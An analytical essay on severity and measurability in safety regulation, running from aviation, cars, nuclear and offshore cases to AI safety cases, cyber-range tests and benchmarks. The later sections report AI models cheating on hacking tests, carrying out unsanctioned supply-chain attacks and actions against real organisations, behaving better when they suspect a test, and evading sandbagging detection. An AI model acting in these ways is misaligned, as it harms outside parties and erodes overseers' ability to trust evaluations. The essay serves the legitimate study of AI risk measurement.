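The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, gives a maximum probability for each class of failure in its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024). DO-178C, a software standard the FAA accepts, assigns a level to each class of failure and a list of objectives to each level.

| Class | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
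|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the plane | About 1 in a billion | A | 71 |

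According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the target for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours. The last limit, at most once in a billion hours for each failure, comes from dividing that target equally among an assumed 100 different failures that could each cause a fatal accident. An aircraft with 1,000 such failures, all at the limit, would have one accident per million hours.

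Engineers can show by calculation that hardware meets the limit, for instance by combining the failure rates of two duplicate sensors. As with several versions of a program, the calculation assumes that the parts fail independently, and the FAA doesn't accept the calculation alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and manufacturers must look for common causes that could disable both parts. They must also limit faults that can stay hidden. In one of the FAA's worked examples, two faults have a combined probability of one in a billion, but the design still doesn't comply because one of them could go unnoticed for 1,000 hours and has a 0.4% chance of being present.

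This system has a top severity category, as a risk matrix does. The FAA counts two deaths as "multiple fatalities", so a failure that would kill two people must meet the same probability limit as one that would kill 400.

The agency also makes exceptions where nobody can estimate a probability. Evacuations vary too much for a manufacturer to calculate how often a fault in the emergency lighting would matter, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. Software is a much larger exception, because no practical test can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours. For complex systems, the FAA lets manufacturers rely on a disciplined development process, which must be stricter when a possible failure would be more severe.

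### One function under DO-178C

Suppose a computer opens an airliner's spoilers, the wing panels that reduce lift, as soon as the plane has landed. Opening them too early can be deadly. In 1970 a pilot of an Air Canada DC-8 opened them by mistake just above a runway in Toronto, and the damaged plane crashed minutes later, killing all 109 people on board. The manufacturer therefore classes early opening as catastrophic, and the software has to meet Level A.

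The developers first write down what the software must do. In this invented example, the spoilers may open only if the wheels are spinning and at least one of the two main landing gear legs is carrying weight, so one faulty sensor can't open them in flight. The developers link each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. They must also account for any code that serves no requirement. At Level A, someone other than the author has to check much of this work.

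DO-178C also sets how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. At Level C, they must run every statement, which for this rule might take one simulated landing. At Level B, they must also make the rule evaluate to both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each input can change the result on its own, which takes four tests for this rule.

| Test | Wheels spinning | Weight on left leg | Weight on right leg | Spoilers should open |
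|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the wheels, tests 1 and 3 only in the left leg, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right leg. Engineers could easily try all eight combinations of three inputs. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, but this method can need as few as 21 tests.

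The tests can still miss a fatal mistake. Suppose a programmer misplaces a bracket, so that the spoilers open either when the wheels are spinning and the left leg carries weight, or whenever the right leg carries weight. The faulty program passes all four tests, yet one bad sensor on the right leg could open the spoilers in flight. Replacing test 2 with a case where only the right leg carries weight would satisfy the same rule and catch the mistake. DO-178C therefore also relies on reviewers who read the requirements and ask which cases are missing.

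An inspector can verify all of these steps without knowing the software's failure rate. Finding out how much safer the steps make the software is harder. Investigators have blamed few, if any, fatal airliner crashes on code that departed from its requirements, and flying has become much safer since the first version of the standard appeared in 1982. But engines, pilot training and collision warnings improved over the same period, and no airline flew similar planes with less carefully written software for comparison.

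The record also includes at least one serious near miss. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched nose-down off Western Australia, injuring 119 people, because its flight computers mishandled brief false readings from a sensor unit. Australian investigators knew of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours by A330s and the related A340s. One event in 28 million hours is within the limit for a hazardous failure but about 36 times the limit for a catastrophic one, although a single event is not enough to establish a rate.

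### Grading faults in cars

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, also grades the development process, but by more than severity. Engineers score each possible malfunction on three scales: how badly it could hurt people (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where it matters (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (1 to 3). A table gives the required level, but adding the scores gives the same result. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

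| Invented malfunction | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The steering turns by itself at motorway speed | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| A fault that lightly injures people in everyday driving, and that drivers can't avoid | 1 | 4 | 3 | B |
| A fault that kills in a very rare driving situation, and that drivers can't avoid | 3 | 1 | 3 | A |

The deadly fault in the last row gets a less demanding process than the fault that causes light injuries. This can be sensible if the dangerous situation is rare enough, since a carmaker's engineers have limited time. But it also means a standard that accounts for severity can still put a minor hazard ahead of a fatal one, for reasons unrelated to measurability.

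Controllability scores can still depend on testing. A malfunction scores 2 if at least 90% of drivers can usually avoid the harm, and 1 if at least 99% can. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, showing 90% with 95% confidence takes 29 test drivers who all avoid the harm, and showing 99% takes about 300. Carmakers often rely on judgement instead of running such tests.

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a road in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Neither the car nor the driver braked for the lorry's white side against a bright sky. US regulators closed their investigation without finding a defect. The equipment had worked as designed, but the design couldn't handle that scene.

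ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, addresses hazards of this kind by asking developers to look for conditions that could make a system unsafe even when nothing in it is faulty, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, and for ways drivers might foreseeably misuse it. Developers then improve or restrict the system, test it in known dangerous situations, and search for unknown ones. Because that search can never be complete, each company must also justify the level of remaining risk it treats as acceptable. Checking code line by line helps much less here, because when a neural network fails to recognise a lorry, there is no line of code in which a reviewer could find the mistake.

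### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a flight control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The program worked as Boeing had specified, so testing it more thoroughly against that specification would probably not have helped. Boeing had misjudged the severity of an unwanted activation in normal flight, classing it as major on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that the sensor fault would set off. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the FAA's rule on single failures would have prohibited a design that depended on one sensor.

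Grading by severity therefore depends on a prediction, here about how people would behave under stress. Boeing could have tested that prediction more realistically at modest cost, so difficulty of measurement is a poor explanation for the mistake. A better one is that Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep the MAX similar enough to older 737s that airlines would not have to pay for simulator training, and a fuller account of MCAS might have put that at risk.

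In December 2018, before the second 737 MAX crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Congress reformed aircraft certification in 2020, and the FAA cites that law as the reason its 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and the time pilots need to respond.

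### Small leaks at Three Mile Island

Before 1979, American nuclear regulators concentrated on the worst equipment failure they could imagine, a break in a huge pipe carrying the reactor's cooling water. Critics of safety standards usually ask for this approach.

The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 began with small faults. A relief valve opened as it should when pressure rose, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The President's Commission on the accident found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, which badly damaged the reactor. Very little radiation escaped, and the commission expected negligible effects on physical health.

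The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident at Three Mile Island, described a "preoccupation" with large-break accidents and a belief that if plants could control those, nobody needed to worry about lesser ones. A large break happens so fast that machines must respond automatically. A small leak develops slowly, so the outcome depends on the operators, whose training and control room had received too little attention. The commission pointed out that combinations of small failures are also much more common than huge breaks.

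The commission also criticised the industry for equating compliance with safety. The regulator gave its closest attention to parts labelled "safety-related". The relief valve wasn't labelled this way because a second valve behind it could block the leak, and the second valve wasn't because the relief valve was in front of it.

Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, noted in his *Supplemental View*, however, that engineers had analysed and predicted this type of accident before 1979. A major government study in 1975 had estimated that small breaks contributed more than large ones to the risk of a meltdown, but the regulator had not changed its priorities in response.

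Three Mile Island is weaker evidence against putting severity first than it looks. Regulators had ranked failures by how dramatic they were at the start, but a small leak could also end in a meltdown. Ranking by the worst outcome would have included both dramatic failures and small leaks. Measurability may also have played a part, since engineers could more easily calculate how water and steam behave after a pipe breaks than predict what a confused operator would do.

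### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas into pipelines connected to Piper Alpha, which fed the fire, and 167 people died.

At the time of the Piper Alpha disaster, offshore safety rules mostly prescribed particular equipment and left nobody responsible for judging a platform as a whole. Government inspectors visited Piper Alpha shortly before the disaster but did not find the serious weaknesses in its control of maintenance work. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in 1990. On his advice, the government moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, and from 1992 new regulations required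 every operator to submit a safety case and get it accepted.

The operator has to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that its management can control them and that it has made the risks as low as reasonably practicable. In Britain, that last requirement means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The operator can't dismiss explosions just because no rule mentions them, and it can choose the protection that suits its platform.

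The argument can still depend on a probability that nobody can measure. Suppose a blast wall costs £2 million and would save 50 people in an explosion that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. Over 20 years the wall would save one life on average, and most regulators would expect the operator to build it. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the cost per life saved is £20 million, and the operator could make a good case for not building it. No platform has a long enough record to show which probability is right.

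British waters haven't had another disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but that is only mild evidence that safety cases work. There had been one such disaster in about 21 years of offshore production before the new regime. If disasters had continued at that rate, there would be about a 16% chance of none in the 38 years since. Reported oil and gas leaks have also fallen, although companies made other changes at the same time. For example, a 1989 rule required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines, the kind of detailed requirement that safety cases were meant to replace. In 2007, after inspecting nearly 100 offshore installations, the regulator still found poorly maintained safety equipment on many of them.

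The most notorious failure of a safety case involved the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the fleet a year or two earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the disaster, found that the safety case was full of errors and left many hazards open or unclassified. He concluded that a careful one would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss.

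In his 2009 report, Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years. People had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that assumption. He proposed calling such documents "risk cases", to encourage their writers to look for danger, and making them shorter and easier to understand. An inspector can easily check that a safety case exists, so if nobody with the necessary expertise challenges its content, its existence can become another proxy for safety.

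### Arguing that an AI model is safe

AI developers have started to write similar arguments about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk on how to build such a case, describes writing a couple of pages on each of nine pathways to harm to explain why the risk was low. These arguments go further than NIST's request that companies document the risks they cannot measure, because the developer also has to explain why it thinks each risk is acceptable.

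Anthropic published a fuller argument in August 2026. Its 186-page report covers three threats, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the misalignment part is more formal than those on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the case rests on eight claims, which fall roughly into these groups:

- The models probably don't have strong abilities that they hide from testers.
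- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about would probably do little harm, and severe misalignment across all situations that testers have missed is very unlikely.
- Misalignment that appears only in particular situations is a low risk.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably, or in the worst case "somewhat likely", prevent it.
- The company has considered the right threats, and it is unlikely that anyone has deliberately made a model misaligned.

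Readers can challenge each claim separately, which is an advantage over a single cell in a risk matrix. But the claims may not be independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that tests would miss a misaligned model and a 10% chance that monitoring would fail to stop it. If the two are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If monitoring also fails in 80% of the cases that tests miss, both fail 8% of the time. Anthropic lists hidden abilities and models' awareness of being tested among the main limitations of its argument, and either could weaken several claims at once.

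METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). As a best guess, the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

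This criticism matters more for future models than for the ones METR reviewed. The argument that a model can't cause a catastrophe gets weaker as the model becomes more capable, and Anthropic would then have to rely on the evidence that METR found inadequate. The company had already raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

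METR had reached a similar verdict on another part of the company's February report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion, mostly because of evidence that had emerged since, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, again accepted that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

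A safety case can also be wrong about whether its safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's headline suggests that Anthropic disclosed that filters against bioweapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi also highlights a case in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures, whereas BAE's paperwork on the Nimrod had mostly made the aircraft look safer than it was. But the failures also show that outsiders need to check how a company operates, as well as the reasoning in its safety case.

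Outside reviewers depend on the company for access. The October review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their work. Readers can see METR's conclusions about risk but can't check much of the evidence behind them.

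Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that auditing is premature while companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could prove wrong. Even good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. Sharing evidence more openly could help researchers develop better methods, but some of it is commercially valuable, and some could help people misuse the models.

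Offshore operators face a stronger check, because they can't run a platform until the regulator accepts their safety case. METR has no power to delay a model. Even a regulator with that power would have less information than Britain's offshore inspectors, who know how gas burns and have records of thousands of leaks.

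## Can severe AI hazards be made measurable?

Researchers cannot safely let an AI system attempt a disaster to see whether it would cause one. Instead, they describe how the harm would come about, choose an earlier step that they can safely reproduce in a laboratory, measure how often a model completes it, and use the result to argue how dangerous the model would be outside the laboratory.

A criminal could use a model to shut down a hospital's computers. For patients to be harmed, the model would have to break into the network and take control of it, and the hospital would have to fail to restore its systems in time. Testers can't attack a hospital, but they can build an imitation network and see whether the model takes control of it.

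This reasoning can fail at every link, so the measured step may not track the harm, as can happen with a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial. The criminal may take a different route, such as bribing an employee. Breaking in may not be what limits attacks, if gangs already have access to more hospitals than they have time to extort. The score may be too low because the testers gave the model too little computing time, or too high because the model cheated, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in all its tests of hacking ability. The real hospital may also have security staff that the imitation lacks.

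### Breaking into simulated networks

Researchers have come closer to measuring hacking than any other severe AI hazard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced systems for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It at first adapted public hacking puzzles, but Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented how defenders monitor a network. AISI therefore began building "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with many connected machines.

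The first range that an AI model completed was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company that would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model completed an average of 22 steps in April 2026 and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported better results for a newer version of the same model. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports its tests of three OpenAI models on that range.

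| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, which includes industrial systems | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
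| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, small differences mean little. If both versions of Claude Mythos Preview had a true success rate on The Last Ones of 45%, their combined average, the newer one would have had about a 13% chance of finishing at least three successes ahead. Its success on Cooling Tower, which the older version had failed to complete, is better evidence of progress. Luck could explain much less of the Zero Energy results. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 runs rule out a true success rate below 78%, at 95% confidence.

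The runs were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run cost about $50.

Zero Energy therefore comes close to providing a measure of a model's ability to break in. But no standards body has agreed on it, and it may not be useful for long. AISI's chief executive had expected the range to hold out for much longer, and once a model succeeds every time, the range can't distinguish it from a stronger one. If a committee took three years to write a standard that named a particular range, that range would be obsolete before the standard was finished. The committee could instead require testers to use a range that the best current models sometimes fail.

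### From the simulation to real attacks

AISI's tests show what the models can do in a particular network under particular conditions, which Zorz (2026) describes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, one Windows security feature was off, and the software lacked recent updates. The models only had to obtain one administrator's credentials and did not have to steal or destroy anything.

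The absence of defenders may matter most. Suppose a company's security team has a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. An attack that takes 15.4 hours would succeed 45% of the time, and one that takes 42.6 hours only 11% of the time. If the team's chance were 20% each hour, the faster attack would succeed about 3% of the time. The same laboratory result could therefore correspond to very different levels of danger, depending on the defenders' hourly chance of stopping an attack, which the laboratory did not measure.

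The result could also be an underestimate, because the models might do better with more computing time, better tools or a human guide. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

Irregular, a second evaluator, found a similar trend with different tests. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Success on "hard" challenges rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any in the top "elite" tier. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so Irregular's difficulty labels may be a poor guide to what is difficult for AI.

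The strongest check comes from real attacks. After the launch of Claude Mythos Preview, sceptics observed that GPT-5.5 had scored similarly on many tests without causing a catastrophe, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but that attacks had not risen comparably. By 24 November, however, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

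That sequence only partly supports the link between the tests and the harm, because the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, while the models in Zero Energy had to devise new techniques. Many attackers also used cheap open models, which anyone can download. In mid-2026 AISI estimated that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones at hacking. If that gap persists, criminals could have a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, by mid-2027. The test may be more useful as an early warning than as a measure of present danger.

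### Loss of control

To assess loss of control, testers have to find out whether a model could escape its operators and also whether it would try.

Answering the first question resembles running a hacking test. AISI's RepliBench divides self-replication into smaller tasks, such as obtaining computing power and copying the model's files. SandboxEscapeBench tests whether a model can break out of a sandbox, the closed environment where testers run it. Specialised tests like these cover abilities missing from the popular benchmarks analysed in *Bench-2-CoP*.

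It is harder to establish whether a model would try to cause harm. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. Testers can count these attempts, but the count may not show what a model would do in real use, because the model may have misunderstood its instructions or assumed that nothing in the simulation was real.

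A clean test result is also weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, a model that behaves well in 3,000 varied scenarios could still misbehave as often as once in 1,000. Over a million similar tasks a day, that could mean 1,000 failures daily. The testers may also never have thought of the dangerous situation.

The step with the least evidence is the last one, from one improper act by a model to a permanent loss of control. Researchers can study how a break-in leads to harm because hospitals have suffered many cyberattacks, but nobody has a comparable record for loss of control. A better test of escape would make the first steps measurable, but the rest would still depend on argument.

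### Manipulation on a large scale

Researchers can measure persuasion directly by asking people for their opinions before and after they talk to a chatbot. AISI published one such study, covering almost 77,000 people and 707 political issues, in *Science* in December 2025. Training a model specifically to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive.

Few tests of AI risk are as large or as close to real human behaviour as this experiment, but it leaves out most of the steps that would lead to a severe harm. The participants had agreed to talk about politics, whereas in ordinary life people can close the window, hear the other side's chatbot or not vote. The experiment also could not measure the effects of confiding in the same assistant for years.

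A chatbot's reach may matter more than its persuasiveness. Suppose a chatbot changes the votes of 2% of the people who discuss an election with it. If 5% of voters discuss the election with it, it changes 0.1% of the votes. If half of all voters do, because the chatbot comes with their phones, it changes 1%, which could decide a close election. Laboratory experiments measure the 2%, but the share of voters who discuss the election with the chatbot depends on the company's market share and on what voters choose to talk about.

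Researchers could not ethically manipulate a real election to test the whole causal path. Companies have the data to study instead how their products affect opinions in normal use, but they may not want to publish the results.

### Combining the steps

When no single test covers the whole path to harm, quantitative risk modelling can combine evidence about the separate steps. Analysts split a scenario into steps, ask experts how likely each step is to succeed if the earlier ones have, and multiply the probabilities. In this invented example, criminals lock the files of small companies and demand a ransom.

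| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 75 |
| Attacks per group per year | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of then taking control | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 40% | 40% |
| Successful attacks per year | 40 | 120 |
| Loss per successful attack | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Total loss per year | $20 million | $60 million |

AI triples the loss in this example, but every input is a guess. Suppose the experts estimate the number of groups, the attacks per group, the overall chance of success and the loss per attack, and are 90% sure that each true value lies between half and twice their central estimate. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each from its range, multiplies them and repeats this thousands of times. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the 90% range for the loss with AI runs from about $15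 million to $240 million. A few very bad outcomes pull the average above the central estimate of the loss, to about $86 million. If the experts are instead too optimistic or too pessimistic about everything at once, the range runs from less than $4 million to $960 million.

The research group SaferAI used this approach for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, and a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the method. The team showed experts hacking tasks of increasing difficulty and asked how much a model that could complete each one would help an attacker. Nine security experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, then discussed their reasons and answered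 again. For the other scenarios, the team had an AI model answer as five different experts.

Late-2025 AI increased the estimated losses in seven of the nine scenarios, but the differences between the estimates may be the more useful finding. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The two groups agreed fairly well on the probability of each step but not on the number of attackers or the damage. One human expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure without it, perhaps because the expert overlooked the starting value.

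The input data were also poor. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often hide their losses. No suitable benchmark measured the ability to deceive employees, so the experts had to infer it from hacking tasks. The model left out new defences and did not treat rare catastrophic attacks separately, although these could account for much of the expected harm. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

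The method still has an advantage over a risk matrix. Two experts who both choose "likelihood 4" on a matrix can't tell whether they agree. If instead one puts the chance of getting in at 20% and the other at 60%, they know what to argue about and which experiment might settle it. But a second panel could produce a very different total, so a standard could not use it as a pass mark. The standard could instead require a company to publish its model, inputs and experts' disagreements, all of which an inspector can verify.

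### Incidents and near misses

Incident reports can supply some of the missing data. Besides the OpenAI and Anthropic models that reached outside systems in the summer of 2026, models from Google and Meta also did so during security tests. Martin notes that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. In a routine hacking test at AISI, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute published an account, changed its security and investigated why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack.

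These cases can reveal weaknesses that a planned experiment might miss. Several test environments failed, although the testers had not set out to test the environments themselves. An investigator can also trace what the model did and identify the safeguard that failed, as accident investigators do after a gas leak.

Incident counts are harder to use. If one company reports four incidents in 10,000 test runs and another reports two in 1,000, the first has more incidents but a fifth of the rate. A regulator who doesn't know the number of runs could draw the wrong conclusion. A company that looks harder for incidents will also find more. Laws that require companies to report serious harm help little, because a near miss may cause no harm.

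Near misses also predict disasters only where both have the same causes, as the history of the accident pyramid showed. When a model strays outside a test because someone misconfigured the network, the incident is good evidence about weak containment but much poorer evidence about a model that deliberately hides from its operators. Deliberate hiding might never be reported at all.

### What safety benchmarks leave out

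Most published safety tests fall far short of this kind of analysis. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers and 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Without severity levels, a benchmark can count a rude answer and a recipe for poison as equal failures.

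The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reached similar conclusions in 2025 after reviewing about 100 earlier studies. It found that many benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest, that developers can game them, and that the answers may have been in the models' training data. A regulator that relied on such scores could conclude that a model was safer when it was only better prepared for the test.

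Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often people make that kind of request, and they apply this to an older model, Claude 3 Haiku. Their published results for violence and sexual content don't match their own formula and may be swapped, so the last column below gives recalculated results for all four categories.

| Type of request | Requests refused | Share of real requests | Answers given per million requests |
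|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

This makes the score reflect actual use more closely, but on its own it could worsen the bias towards minor hazards. Sexual content would get about 800 times as much weight as self-harm, although an answer that encourages suicide may do far more damage. Yu and colleagues also want benchmarks to include severity. Someone then has to decide how many unwanted sexual stories are as bad as one death, which can't be determined by measurement.

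### When a model recognises the test

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests because the company had programmed them to detect the tests. An AI model can develop this kind of behaviour without anyone programming it.

In April 2026, AISI placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows how much an agent can learn from its test environment, but it doesn't show that the agent changed its behaviour.

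In 2025, Anthropic found some evidence that a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated audit. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of that suspicion, it misbehaved somewhat more in some tests.

A model's awareness that it is being tested affects some results much more than others. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, so it had the ability to do so, whatever it believed about its surroundings. A failure proves less, because a model might hide an ability. An AISI team tried ten methods of detecting models that a separate team had trained to underperform, but could not reliably tell them from honest ones. Good behaviour is the weakest evidence, since a model that recognises the test may behave well only there. The tests are therefore better at showing that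 a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe, which is what a safety standard normally has to establish.

### Does the neglect move elsewhere?

A good test for one severe hazard could draw effort away from the others, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when tasks compete for the same people. AISI's blog is a rough indication of this. Between February and July 2026, it published at least seven posts on models' hacking ability. From January to October, it published two on models' influence on people, one about whether chatbots admit to being AI and one about flattery, and neither measured manipulation on a large scale.

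That is weak evidence of displacement. The number of blog posts on a topic is a poor measure of the staff hours spent on it, and hacking ability was improving so fast that it probably deserved extra attention. The institute also published repeatedly on sabotage, escape and monitoring, where tests are much less mature, so it did not simply choose the topics with the best metrics.

Work on one hazard can also help with another. AISI discovered its agents' unsanctioned attacks because it was testing their hacking ability, and the secure environments it needs for one kind of test are useful for the other. Companies may also respond well to new metrics. Under OpenAI's 2025 criteria, a severe hazard could be left off the main list because nobody could test for it, so a good test would remove one reason for excluding it.

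Hazards that don't arise from any single model will be harder to measure. Whether AI concentrates power in a few hands depends on ownership, laws and elections, which laboratory tests of a model can't reproduce. Hazards nobody has thought of have no dedicated tests either, and only 2 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed searched for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

A regulator could require companies to reserve part of their testing budget for such searches and to staff them with people who don't also run the standard tests. An inspector could verify the money, staff and hours spent, but not whether the searches had missed something.
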